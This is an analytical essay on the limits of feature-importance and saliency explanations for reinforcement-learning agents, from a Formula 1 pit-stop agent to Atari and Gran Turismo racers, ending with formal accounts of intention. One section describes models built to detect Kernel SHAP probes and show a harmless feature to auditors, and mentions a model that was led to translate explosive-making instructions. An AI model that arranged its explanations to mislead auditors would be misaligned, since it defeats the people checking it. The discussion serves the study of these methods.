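Four tests check whether the gap behind is more than 1.740 seconds, more than 1.800, at most 6.390 and more than 0.300. Together they establish only that the gap is between 1.800 and 6.390 seconds, so counting them separately would give the misleading impression that RSRL was mainly tracking the gap behind. The test for 0.300 comes last, and every lap that reaches it has already passed the test for 1.800, so it can't separate any laps and may be a misprint.

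Even without repetition, the number of tests wouldn't measure importance. A tree may need several tests to pick out an interval of a minor feature but only one to use a decisive feature. A test on the path also makes no difference to the action if both of its branches end in "no pit", which could easily happen since RSRL stays out on 93% of laps. To find out whether the test on the gap ahead matters, a reader would have to follow its other branch, for gaps of 4.560 seconds or less, and see which action the tree gives for this lap.

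The larger problem is that the path and the counterfactual both describe the tree. The counterfactual method finds the tree's nearest endpoint with the desired action, without using RSRL. Thomas and colleagues report that the tree agreed with RSRL on 92.6% of laps in 100 simulated races. A tree that always predicted "no pit" would have agreed on 93.3%. The actual tree matched only 45 of RSRL's 342 stops and none of the 58 for softs. It predicted a stop for softs 13 times, and RSRL did something else each time.

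Thomas and colleagues find it interesting that 4.503 more laps would take the car to lap 14, the lap on which Max Verstappen, who won the real race, stopped for soft tyres. Given the tree's record, this is very weak evidence of when RSRL would make that stop.

### Sampling error

Programs that estimate Shapley values from a sample of coalitions can give a different ranking each time they run.

Suppose two features have true attributions of 300 and 280, and each estimate has a standard error of 15. The standard error of the difference is then about 21, and roughly one run in six puts the features in the wrong order. Four times as many samples would halve the standard errors and reduce this to about one run in 33. If the second feature's true attribution were 200, runs with the original sample size would almost never misorder them.

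Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, propose a test for whether a feature's rank is reliable. It compares the top feature's lead with the uncertainty in the estimates, then repeats this for each following feature until it can't confirm a rank. They applied it to neural networks on five datasets, using 30 inputs from each and repeating the calculation 50 times per input. On German Credit, which covers 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, the test couldn't confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at the usual 5% error level. For at least one input, it could confirm the first six ranks at one of the error levels they tried.

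The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, so halving the lead quadruples the number. Goldwasser and Hooker also built a method that keeps sampling only where the order is in doubt. For one person in a census dataset, marital status led by so much that the method used only its initial 100 samples for that feature. *SHAP@k* (2023) similarly aims to identify the top few features with a stated probability of being right.

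A ranking that summarises many examples also depends on which examples are chosen. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated 75 feature weights from different sets of 2,000 prompts. Between sets, 77% to 80% of the weights kept the same sign, but only two to four of the top five features were the same.

A plot with only fourteen features, like RSRL's, needn't have sampling error. But computation becomes a problem for agents with more inputs, and for explanations of the outcome. Beechey and Şimşek's FastSVERL addresses both problems by training networks to predict the coalition values for behaviour, outcome or prediction, and another network to predict the Shapley values. Once trained, FastSVERL can explain any state in a single pass.

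Beechey and Şimşek could check its accuracy in a version of Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, where exact values are available. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour and outcome coalition values and for the outcome attributions. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 0.1 per value, which matters little for a bar of 2.5 but could reverse two bars that differ by 0.05. They don't report how often the ranking was correct. In versions with up to 36 features, training converged reliably, but nobody can compute the exact values needed to check accuracy.

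FastSVERL can also fall behind an agent that is still learning. In one experiment, the explaining networks learned alongside the agent. Their error rose sharply as the agent's play improved when they received only one or two updates per agent update, but it stayed fairly low with ten or fifty.

### Retraining the same agent

Even without estimation error, a ranking describes only one trained network. Fisher and colleagues therefore apply their measure of reliance to a whole class of models. Two models may predict about equally well even though one relies heavily on a feature that the other barely uses. The range from the lowest to the highest reliance among such models shows how much the choice of model matters.

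The lap-number and tyre-age policies for pit stops are an extreme case. They behave identically in the data, but each policy's marginal plot assigns all the importance to a feature that the other policy ignores. Each plot is accurate for its own policy, but neither shows that a good strategy has to use the feature it ranks first.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that if training can produce two models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no ranking can match each model, stay the same after retraining and rank every pair. This result is close to a restatement of its premise. Their survey is more informative about how often the problem matters. They found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 retrained models, which in their tests cut the rate of reversals to below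 1% and left interchangeable features tied. The average is a good way to learn which features this kind of training tends to use, but an engineer responsible for one deployed agent needs that agent's own attributions, even if retraining would change them.

Other studies found more stable rankings. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) compared SHAP rankings across random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. On data from elite football, the average rank correlation was 0.990 for random forests, which combine many decision trees, and 0.909 for neural networks. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) ranked genes and found that, with Integrated Gradients, a gene's position typically varied between seeds by about 10% of the list's length, compared with 28% for unrelated rankings. In a list of fourteen features, 10% would be one or two places,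 which is enough to change which feature ranks first if the top scores are close.

These models were predictors, and the evidence for agents is less direct. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Henderson and colleagues (2018) trained agents with several leading algorithms and changed only the seed. Performance during training differed so much that the learning curves didn't overlap. But agents that perform differently probably use their inputs differently, so this result doesn't show whether equally good agents do too.

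*Why2Speak* (2026) comes closer by measuring how much a policy's behaviour depended on something the researchers disturbed, compared with control disturbances. Three training runs with a reward for accuracy gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant, so a researcher with only one run would have been confident about a sign that another run reversed. Three runs are few, and the measure isn't a feature ranking, but the results show that reinforcement learning can produce different dependences from the same reward. Thomas and colleagues' plot comes from a single network, the best performer they found for Bahrain. Without plots for other RSRL networks trained on the same race, we can't tell whether Gap Ahead is usually so prominent.

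### Arranging the result

The discriminatory models that Slack and colleagues built in 2020 show how a developer could deliberately make a feature-importance plot misleading. A detector in each model switches it to a harmless feature when the input is one of Kernel SHAP's artificial mixtures. Since most of the inputs behind the plot are mixtures, the harmless feature gets a tall bar.

One defence is to evaluate the model only on realistic inputs, as ManifoldShap does, which removes the difference that the detector relies on. The auditor then needs a good way to decide which inputs are realistic, and a developer who knows the auditor's criterion could try to design a model that evades it. An attacker can also manipulate the input instead of the model. Sarpong and Commey report that small adversarial changes can produce almost any attribution map while barely affecting the prediction.

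If nobody has fixed the method in advance, a developer with six methods and a choice of backgrounds can often find a plot that ranks an awkward feature lower, without tampering with anything. Asking for several methods that agree helps, but less so if the developer trained the model to make them agree, because their agreement is then no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes such training to spare users from conflicting explanations.

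### Large gaps and exact orders

A large difference between two bars is better evidence than their order, particularly if it persists across repeated calculations. If three features have attributions of 300, 280 and 40, a reader can be fairly confident that the first two contribute more than the third, but not about which of those two contributes more. It helps to report close features as tied or treat correlated ones as a single feature. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues for attributing outputs to groups, after showing that separate attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. For RSRL, the three gaps could form a group called "traffic". Its bar would depend less on how a particular network divides its reliance among the gaps, but would no longer show the car ahead separately.

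If a difference in importance between two features persists when the same method runs again on the same network, it isn't due to sampling error. If it persists across retrained networks, it probably reflects the task and the training. Agreement between methods makes it less likely that the difference comes from one method's definition of importance, but the methods can still be wrong in the same way. For example, SHAP and Integrated Gradients would both give the gap feature a tall bar in the invented race where it had no effect on the choice.

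For lap 10, progress through the race appears in the plot, the tree's path and the counterfactual. The path and the counterfactual count as one source because they come from the same tree, which predicts stops poorly. The case for Gap Ahead is weaker because it rests on a tall bar from one network and a single test in that tree.

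## From importance to attention

Suppose the bar for Gap Ahead kept its height across methods and retrained networks. It would still be unclear what it means to say that RSRL is "looking towards the car ahead", because "attends to" can mean at least three things:

- Sensitivity: the agent's output changes when the thing changes.
- Selection: the agent picks the thing out of everything available to it and processes it further, at the expense of the rest.
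- Representation: something inside the agent stands for the thing as what it is, for example as a rival car.

At best, an importance score is evidence of sensitivity.

People usually think of looking as selective. *The racer's gaze* (Lappi, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2025), a study of a professional racing driver's eye movements, describes gaze as partly determining when, from where and for how long a person samples visual information. A strategist studying the gap to the car ahead isn't reading the tyre data at that moment. RSRL doesn't select its input in this way, since it receives the same fourteen features on every lap. It could still select internally, because a recurrent network can learn to let only some information into its memory. Finding out whether it does would require examining the network's internal activity, which a bar chart of inputs doesn't show.

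Shapley plots can give a false impression of selective attention. The efficiency axiom fixes the bars' total, so a larger share for one feature leaves less for the others, as when a person divides limited attention. But the total would be the same even if the network had no limit on how much it could process.

The plot shows even less about what the agent represents. Gap Ahead measures the gap to the next car in the race order. If RSRL's car is fifth, 12 seconds behind the fourth-placed car, Gap Ahead is 12 even if a backmarker is one second in front on the track. A strategist who talks about "the car ahead" may well mean the backmarker, which could hold her car up, but none of RSRL's inputs describes it.

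If the fourth-placed car then pits, Gap Ahead jumps to the distance to the third-placed car, so the same input now measures the gap to a different rival. RSRL's position improves by one place on that lap, so a network could learn to distinguish a change of rival from a rival pulling away. A tall bar doesn't show that it has learned this, because a network that used the gap only as a number to help forecast the finishing place could have an identical bar.

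### Forty-six claims about focus

Researchers read importance plots as showing what an agent focuses on long before RSRL. Their plots were saliency maps, mostly for agents that play Atari video games from the screen image. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen surveyed 90 papers that cited the main methods for drawing such maps. Eleven of the papers used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total.

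All 46 claims equated the salient parts of the picture with what the agent was focusing on. Forty also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with additional experimental evidence.

Some claims are modest, such as the remark that an agent playing Pong attends to little besides its own paddle, but others go further. In the driving game Enduro, the player has to pass a set number of cars each day. When one agent had nearly finished, the salient area moved from the cars to the counter, and the researchers wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". In the submarine game Seaquest, another team wrote that their agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

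Atrey and colleagues object that such conclusions are subjective and that some can't be tested. For example, they ask how anyone could show that an agent had not "misunderstood" a diver. They also suspect that viewers project their own way of seeing onto the maps. People learn a game by sorting what's on the screen into objects and working out how the objects affect one another, so they tend to assume that a bright patch over a ball means the network has a concept of a ball.

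### Moving the tunnel, the score and the enemies

To make the claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each one in a fixed form:

> {Concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of this kind by changing the game in ToyBox, a version of the Atari games in which researchers can set facts such as where each object is. The game itself drew the altered pictures, whereas a saliency method that blurs a patch of the screen changes only the pixels and produces a picture the game would never show. The researchers reasoned that a trained network's representations are fixed, so if a saliency map reveals one of them, the salience should stay with the object when the object moves.

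Three types of map were drawn for agents trained on the games Breakout and Amidar. Jacobian maps show the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. Perturbation maps show how much the output changes when a small region is blurred, and object maps show how much it changes when a whole object is masked.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out rows of bricks. Good players open a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball gets behind the wall and destroys them from above. Saliency maps often highlight the area around such a tunnel, and people have concluded that the bricks there are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball toward it.

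Atrey and colleagues shifted the brick pattern sideways. This left the tunnel intact, so its salience should have hardly changed, but it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, and mirroring the scene. The salience still didn't follow the tunnel. They concluded that the salience depended heavily on location.

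This is good evidence against using the map to show that the agent recognises tunnels. It is weaker evidence about whether the agent aims at them, because the researchers measured salience, not where the ball went. An agent could aim at tunnels everywhere and still have a map that varied with position, for instance if its possible actions were more evenly matched in some positions than in others.

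Amidar is a game like Pac-Man, in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. Surprisingly, the displayed score was often as salient as the figure of the player. One possible reason was that the agent used the score as a guide to how far along a memorised route it was. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps.
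- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 time steps.
- They fixed it at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and reduced it by 1 to 20 at every step.

The researchers followed the first 1,000 time steps and averaged over 50 samples. All four changes affected the reward to different degrees, usually because the agent died early. Yet the score's salience over time stayed close to its pattern in the unaltered game. The researchers measured how far the reward and the salience each departed from normal at each time step, then correlated the two. The correlations ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 for object maps, and none exceeded 0.29 for any of the three types of map. All but one of the object-map correlations are described as insignificant in the paper's text, but three of the four are significant in its table. All four are weak in any case,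 since even the largest accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

The maps correctly showed that the agent was sensitive to the displayed score, since altering the score changed how well it played. But they looked much the same whether the agent was doing well or badly, so they couldn't show what it was using the score for.

The third claim was about the enemies in Amidar. They seemed more salient when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoid them. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames of a game and correlated the salience of each of the five enemies with its distance from the player. Then they moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away. If the claim were true, salience and distance should have a clear negative correlation in both the recorded frames and the altered ones.

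| Type of map | Correlations as the game ran | Correlations when researchers moved the enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Object | −0.298 to 0.119 | −0.063 to 0.039 |
| Perturbation | −0.320 to −0.191 | −0.126 to 0.132 |

They describe this as no correlation at all. That seems too strong for the perturbation maps, where all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were close. The effect largely disappeared once the researchers controlled the distance, so a viewer would have seen a real pattern but drawn the wrong conclusion about its cause.

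The study covers only two games and one kind of agent, which had no memory and was trained with A2C, a standard method. The researchers chose the three claims themselves, after watching the agents and looking for striking or popular patterns, so the results don't show what share of the 46 published claims is wrong. They warn that repeated changes would not work well for recurrent agents such as RSRL, because of what these agents can memorise.

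The fixed form is useful even without a simulator, because it makes people say what they mean. For RSRL, it might read "Gap Ahead is salient, so the agent has learned to represent how close the next rival is, resulting in later stops when that rival is within two seconds." Thomas and colleagues made no claim this specific, and another reader might fill in "earlier stops" instead.

It also makes the diver case easier to test than Atrey and colleagues suggest. If the agent has learned one representation for both divers and enemies, it should respond the same way when an enemy replaces the diver. If it instead steers towards divers and away from enemies, it is wrong to say that it misunderstood the divers.

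### Racing agents and human gaze

Reading feature importance as a sign of where an agent focuses is most tempting when the agent drives from camera images, because people use their eyes to drive. Two agents built for the racing game Gran Turismo 7, largely by the same group at Sony AI, are good examples.

Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, trained an agent to drive alone against the clock. It receives a 64-by-64-pixel image and 17 numbers about the car's movement and steering. On three tracks, it beat the best laps of all the human players in the comparison, more than 130,000 per track.

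The researchers used Guided Grad-CAM to draw maps for the steering output. This method multiplies a coarse map from one of the network's later layers by the gradient for each pixel. The maps highlighted distant features such as the horizon and the tree line on long straights, and the nearby kerbs in tight corners. The researchers describe this as the agent's focus and call it "gaze-like", because human drivers look far ahead on straights and at the inside of the bend in corners.

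The maps leave out part of what affects the steering. Guided Grad-CAM was designed for image classifiers, where it makes sense to keep only the evidence for a class. Vasco and colleagues likewise kept only the positive gradients. But the sign of a steering change gives the direction of the turn, so their maps omit the pixels that, if brightened, would steer the car the other way.

They didn't measure anyone's gaze, and relied on two earlier studies of human drivers for the comparison. *Neurobehavioural signatures in race car driving* (Rito Lima, Haar and colleagues, 2020) supports them, though its evidence comes from one driver in one difficult curve. The driver, a Formula E champion and co-author of the study, drove on a wet track. In the curve, his gaze followed the tangent point, where the inside edge of the road appears to reverse direction. On the straights before and after it, he looked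 at the horizon.

The other study fits less well. *Differences between racing and non-racing drivers* (van Leeuwen, de Groot and colleagues, 2017) compared seven racing drivers with ten non-racing drivers in a simulator. In the first corner, the non-racing drivers kept their gaze near the tangent point. The racing drivers looked towards the outside of the corner as they entered it, moved their gaze to and past the tangent point, and then looked outwards again as they left. An agent that concentrated on the inside kerb throughout the corner would resemble the non-racing drivers, who were slower.

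Unlike most of the work in Atrey and colleagues' survey, the 2024 paper includes interventions. At Monza, the agents could still complete laps when the researchers blacked out a random 10% of the pixels, but not 20%. The maps highlighted at most 5% of the pixels, yet blacking out just those made the agents drive significantly worse. This is direct evidence that the agents were sensitive to the highlighted pixels, which mattered more than a random selection of the same size. However, the highlighted pixels probably lie together along edges, so a fairer comparison would also have blacked out other connected strips.

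The maps also highlighted the rear-view mirror at the top of the picture. Vasco and colleagues suggested that the agent was using the view behind to work out where it was on the track. They then trained new agents with the mirror blacked out, and these were still consistently faster than the best human. From this, they concluded that the attention to the mirror is an artefact of training on a track that never changes.

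That result shows that an agent can drive without the mirror, but not that the original agent drove without using it. To find out, the researchers would have had to black out the mirror for the original agent and watch it drive. The original agent may well have relied on the mirror even though the task didn't require it, just as the lap-number policy relied on one of two inputs that always agreed.

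In another test, the researchers changed the time of day in the game, which altered the light and clouds, and the agents could no longer complete a lap. A driver who recognises a kerb as a kerb can usually still do so in the evening. Whatever representation the agents had learned of the highlighted kerbs and tree lines, it depended on how the picture looked at one time of day.

*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to races against other cars. The agent, which has a recurrent memory, regularly won from last place against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. The researchers used Integrated Gradients to map which pixels contributed to its actions during a short stretch of the Spa circuit. They write that the agent focuses on the lower parts of cars and their shadows when near opponents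 "to assess overtaking opportunities", and that it turns to tree lines and skylines on straights.

The baseline may account for part of this pattern. It was a blurred copy of the same picture, and Integrated Gradients scales each pixel's attribution by its difference from the baseline. In a patch of even sky with a brightness of 0.8, the blurred value is also 0.8, so the attribution is zero however strongly the network responds to the sky. At the edge of a dark tree line, the pixel might be 0.2 and its blurred value 0.5, a difference of 0.3. The method therefore favours sharp edges, such as tree lines, skylines and shadows under cars.

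Lee and colleagues also compare the maps to human gaze, but the studies they cite don't support the comparison. They cite *Area of Interest Tracking Techniques for Driving Scenarios* (Nagy, Földesi and Istenes, 2024) as showing that people rely on the shadows and lower parts of cars in competitive driving. That study was about distraction, and its ten volunteers adjusted a car's temperature controls on a straight piece of test track. For tree lines and skylines, they cite van Leeuwen and colleagues, who measured the horizontal angle between a driver's gaze and the tangent point but did not measure whether drivers looked at trees.

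They didn't intervene on the highlighted pixels either. They cite the 2024 result as evidence that such pixels matter, but it came from a different agent and mapping method. When they trained a version without the recurrent memory, it couldn't overtake a single opponent. This suggests that information from earlier frames matters, but doesn't show that the agent used the parts of those frames that the maps highlight.

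The comparison has a deeper problem, because where people look doesn't always show what they use. Lappi and colleagues recorded the gaze of a professional driver over 15 laps of a simulated Barcelona circuit. His eyes stayed on the track ahead, apart from glances at the steering-wheel display and at the braking markers beside the road. Lappi and colleagues suggest that if he used landmarks to judge where he was, he monitored them almost entirely in peripheral vision. So a person can rely on a tree line without looking directly at it. People can also look at something without taking it in, as distracted drivers do.

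An attribution map shows what affects the output, so a human equivalent would show everything a driver relies on, including what he sees from the corner of his eye. An eye tracker instead records where he points the sharpest part of his vision. The Gran Turismo agents can't direct their vision this way, because their camera is fixed to the car and gives them the whole image at uniform resolution ten times a second. Even if their maps matched human gaze perfectly, that would show that similar parts of the scene are useful to both, not that the maps record where the agents look.

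### Networks with attention weights

Some networks do contain a mechanism called attention, and for these the focus reading has more to work with. Such a network assigns a weight to each part of its input and passes on the weighted sum:

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i, \qquad \alpha_i \geq 0, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Here $h_i$ is the network's internal description of part i, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight the network calculates for it. A part with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to c, so the weighting is a form of selection. The weights can be read directly, without any background or attribution method.

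Even so, a large weight needn't mean that the part matters to the output. If two parts carry the same content, so that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 10, then c is 10 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. The rest of the network may also not use what the heavily weighted part contributes. Finally, $h_i$ rarely represents part i alone. In a recurrent network it includes information from neighbouring parts, and in a network with many layers of attention, each layer mixes the parts further.

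In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of networks that process text. The weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction, and Jain and Wallace could construct very different weights that led to nearly the same prediction. They concluded that the weights don't reliably show why a network gave a particular answer.

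Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They mainly objected that Jain and Wallace had made up the alternative weights separately for each example, whereas a real network calculates its weights by one learned rule. They found it harder to train complete networks to have different weights but similar predictions. They also noted that on some of the tasks, a network with equal weights for every word did about as well, so those tasks couldn't show much about attention. In their view, whether attention weights explain anything depends on what one wants from an explanation, and a valid explanation needn't be the only one.

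The two positions are more compatible than the titles suggest. The weights describe one step of the calculation, so they can support a claim about what was selected at that step. Showing that the output depends on the selected part requires a separate test, such as changing that part and checking whether the output changes.

People who build game-playing agents with attention have mostly not tested their interpretations of attention maps by experiment. Nine of the 46 claims in Atrey and colleagues' survey rest on attention maps, and none of the nine was accompanied by an experiment. Some would be easy to check. Mott and colleagues (2019) wrote that their Space Invaders agent places "trip-wires" on both sides of its ship and moves away when a bullet crosses one. Researchers could test this by placing a bullet on a trip-wire, then just outside it, and seeing whether the agent moves away only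 in the first case.

Attention maps don't establish what an agent represents, either. Nikulin and colleagues (2019) saw two of their Breakout agents attend to the area around a tunnel. They thought one agent treated the tunnel as a good way through. They guessed that the other had no concept of a tunnel and struck wherever it had managed to strike before. Either explanation could fit either agent, and telling which is right would require testing the agents in a situation where the two explanations predict different shots.

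### What talk of focus is good for

"The agent is looking at the gap" is often shorthand for saying that its output depends on the gap. The shorthand is harmless if the dependence is real and the listener draws no further conclusion. An engineer deciding which timing channel needs a backup can use the phrase safely, because the decision does not depend on selection or representation.

The reading has also led people to real discoveries, including all three claims in the survey that came with further evidence. Annasamy and Sycara (2019) used object maps and suspected that their Ms Pacman agent had memorised positions instead of learning to collect pellets. They put an extra pellet right beside a path the agent had followed in training, and the agent went past without collecting it. They also noticed that their Space Invaders agent preferred to shoot from the far left, which worked against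 the usual triangular formation of enemies. When they turned the triangle upside down, the agent still shot from the far left and failed to clear the formation.

Rupprecht and colleagues (2018) studied an agent for Seaquest, where the submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. For each action, they generated images in which the agent gave that action a high value. Many of the images showed low oxygen, whichever action they chose, which suggested the agent hadn't learned to connect low oxygen with going up. When they let it play, it died mainly from suffocation rather than collisions.

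These successes don't show how often a hunch from a map is right, since researchers are more likely to publish the hunches that work out. The maps were useful because each one suggested a specific weakness and the researchers then watched what the agent did, in two of the cases after changing the game. Something similar happened with the mirror in Gran Turismo. Vasco and colleagues' explanation of the highlighted pixels may have been wrong, but it led them to train without the mirror, and Lee and colleagues then left it out of their agent's input altogether.

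The shorthand becomes risky when people assume that the agent looks at things the way a person does. A strategist watching the car ahead would notice a damaged wing or a backmarker coming between the two cars. If she believes that RSRL is watching it too, she may assume that its advice accounts for these things, when all it receives about that car is a gap in seconds.

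## From importance to intention

Even if RSRL did watch the car ahead as a strategist would, its aim would still be unknown. To determine that aim, a reader first needs to know what it takes to intend something.

### Definitions of intention

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans. A strategist who intends to stop on lap 15 has settled when to stop. She doesn't reconsider without good reason, she works out what has to happen first, such as warning the crew, and she drops options that conflict with the stop. RSRL may not do any of this. Its action values on lap 10 take later stops into account, but the network calculates new values every lap. Its recurrent memory could hold a decision about lap 15, but the network doesn't have to store one or keep to it.

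Daniel Dennett requires less in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). We take this stance towards a system when we treat it as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. If the predictions are reliable, and a simpler description wouldn't predict as well, Dennett thinks the system really has those beliefs and desires. On this view, RSRL could want to catch the car ahead without storing any plan. But anyone who says it wants this should be able to predict what it will do when that car pits, slows down or retires, and the height of a bar in an importance plot doesn't help them do so.

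Computer scientists have tried to define intention exactly using causal models, which specify how each variable depends on others. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the action not affected that outcome.

The test fails when either of two reasons would have been enough. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and he wants both of them dead. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so by the simple test he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore consider sets of outcomes. An agent intends to affect the variables O by doing a if some set O′ that includes O satisfies

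$$\mathbb{E}[u(a)] \;\leq\; \max_{a' \in \mathrm{REF}(a)} \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a';\; O' \leftarrow o'_a)\bigr]$$

and no smaller part of O′ does. Here u is the agent's utility, and the expectation covers all the situations the agent considers possible. REF(a) is a reference set of alternative actions. The arrow means that the variables in O′ take the values that a would have given them, although the agent does a′ instead. In other words, if the agent could have these effects of a for free, some alternative would be at least as good. The ban on smaller sets keeps side effects out.

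To intend a particular result, the agent must also consider that result possible, and no other result it considers possible may have a higher expected utility. So a surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death, even if the operation causes it.

Whether an agent intends an outcome can depend on the reference set, the alternatives its action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative was no job, but only to impress her if the alternative was another job with the same pay. What RSRL intends by staying out could likewise depend on which kind of stop staying out is compared with.

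Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build on this work in *The Reasons that Agents Act* but find a fault in its definition of intention. They imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and gains utility whenever the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching no matter what the algorithm recommends. Because this is the best possible outcome, the earlier definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep, the one case it can't influence.

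Informally, their own definition is that an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that action at least as good. For example, a racing agent might expect a reward of 800 if it stops now and 700 if it stays out (these numbers are invented). If staying out would be worth 820 when the agent is guaranteed to gain a place either way, then it intended to gain the place by stopping. If staying out would be worth only 760, gaining the place was not enough reason by itself, though it could still be one of several reasons that were enough together.

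The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative policy π̂:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum U\Bigr] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Bigl[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Bigr]$$

U stands for the agent's utilities and Y for a set of variables that includes the intended ones. On the right-hand side, the agent follows π̂, but Y takes the values that π would have produced, only in the circumstances W. This restriction lets the definition leave out the sleeping user. Neither Y nor W may contain more than the inequality needs.

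An agent's utilities and beliefs are usually hidden, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural definition. An agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is fixed in advance. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that would choose the best policy after any change to its environment and would switch policies only for a strictly better one. RSRL is far from this ideal, judging by how the Japan-only version behaved in Abu Dhabi.

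The behavioural test can also miss an intention the agent has. If the car ahead is certain to retire but none of RSRL's fourteen inputs shows it, RSRL's choice can't change, whatever it intends. The test can also attribute an intention the agent lacks. A user asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, the model refused. Read literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made the model recognise what the instructions were for, or changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

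### Inputs and outcomes

These accounts differ, but they all concern what an action is meant to bring about, whereas an importance score concerns the input the agent received before it acted.

For RSRL, the difference rules out the most literal version of the intent reading. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from its decision to its utility. The lap-10 value of Gap Ahead is already fixed when RSRL chooses its lap-10 action, so RSRL can't intend that action to affect it. RSRL could intend a smaller gap on lap 20 or a better finishing place, but the plot has no bar for either. The gap on lap 10 may matter because of what it implies about those later outcomes, or for some other reason.

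Two invented drivers show how little the bars reveal about aims. Each adjusts its speed according to the gap to the car ahead, g, in seconds, and its tyre wear, w. One changes its speed by 4(3 − g) − w km/h and the other by −4(3 − g) − w km/h. The gap is now 1 second and the wear is 2. The background is a gap of 3 seconds on fresh tyres, where neither driver changes its speed.

| | Closes up when the gap is small | Drops back when the gap is small |
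|---|---|---|
| Change of speed | +6 km/h | −10 km/h |
| Attribution of gap | +8 | −8 |
| Attribution of tyre wear | −2 | −2 |
| Bars without signs | Gap 8, tyre wear 2 | Gap 8, tyre wear 2 |

A plot without signs is the same for both drivers, although one seems to be attacking and the other avoiding a fight. Restoring the signs would show which driver speeds up, but not why. The driver that closes up may only be sheltering from the wind to save fuel, while the one that drops back may be cooling its tyres for an attack three laps later.

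### One policy and several goals

A third driver speeds up when the gap is more than one second and slows down when it is less. This driver may be staying within reach to prepare an attack. It may be saving its tyres, if following more closely would make the car slide in the disturbed air. Or it may have learned to imitate recordings of someone who drove this way, and have no aim involving the other car. The bars would be identical in all three cases because the policy is identical.

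The general problem is well known in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call it degeneracy, because a large set of reward functions can make the same policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem as follows. In a given environment, a policy π is optimal for the rewards R if and only if, for every action a,

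$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\geq\; 0$$

R lists the reward for each state, and γ is the discount factor. Multiplying R by the inverse matrix gives the long-run value of each state under the policy. $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ contain the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, under the policy or under action a. The inequality means that, from every state, the policy's own action leads to states that are on average at least as valuable as those that a leads to. Usually many different lists of rewards satisfy it. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because all policies are then equally good.

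Amin and Singh reply that much of this ambiguity is either harmless or removable. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because adding a constant or changing the units never affects what is optimal. Goals that differ in more than this eventually lead to different behaviour if the experimenter can change the environment. For example, the driver who is preparing an attack should go for a gap when the rival runs wide, and the driver who is saving tyres should close up on a track where following does no harm. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose any rules for how actions lead from one state to another needs only a small number of such environments. The experimenter can never rule out an agent that cares about nothing, but they argue that this shouldn't count against the method, because such an agent could behave in any way.

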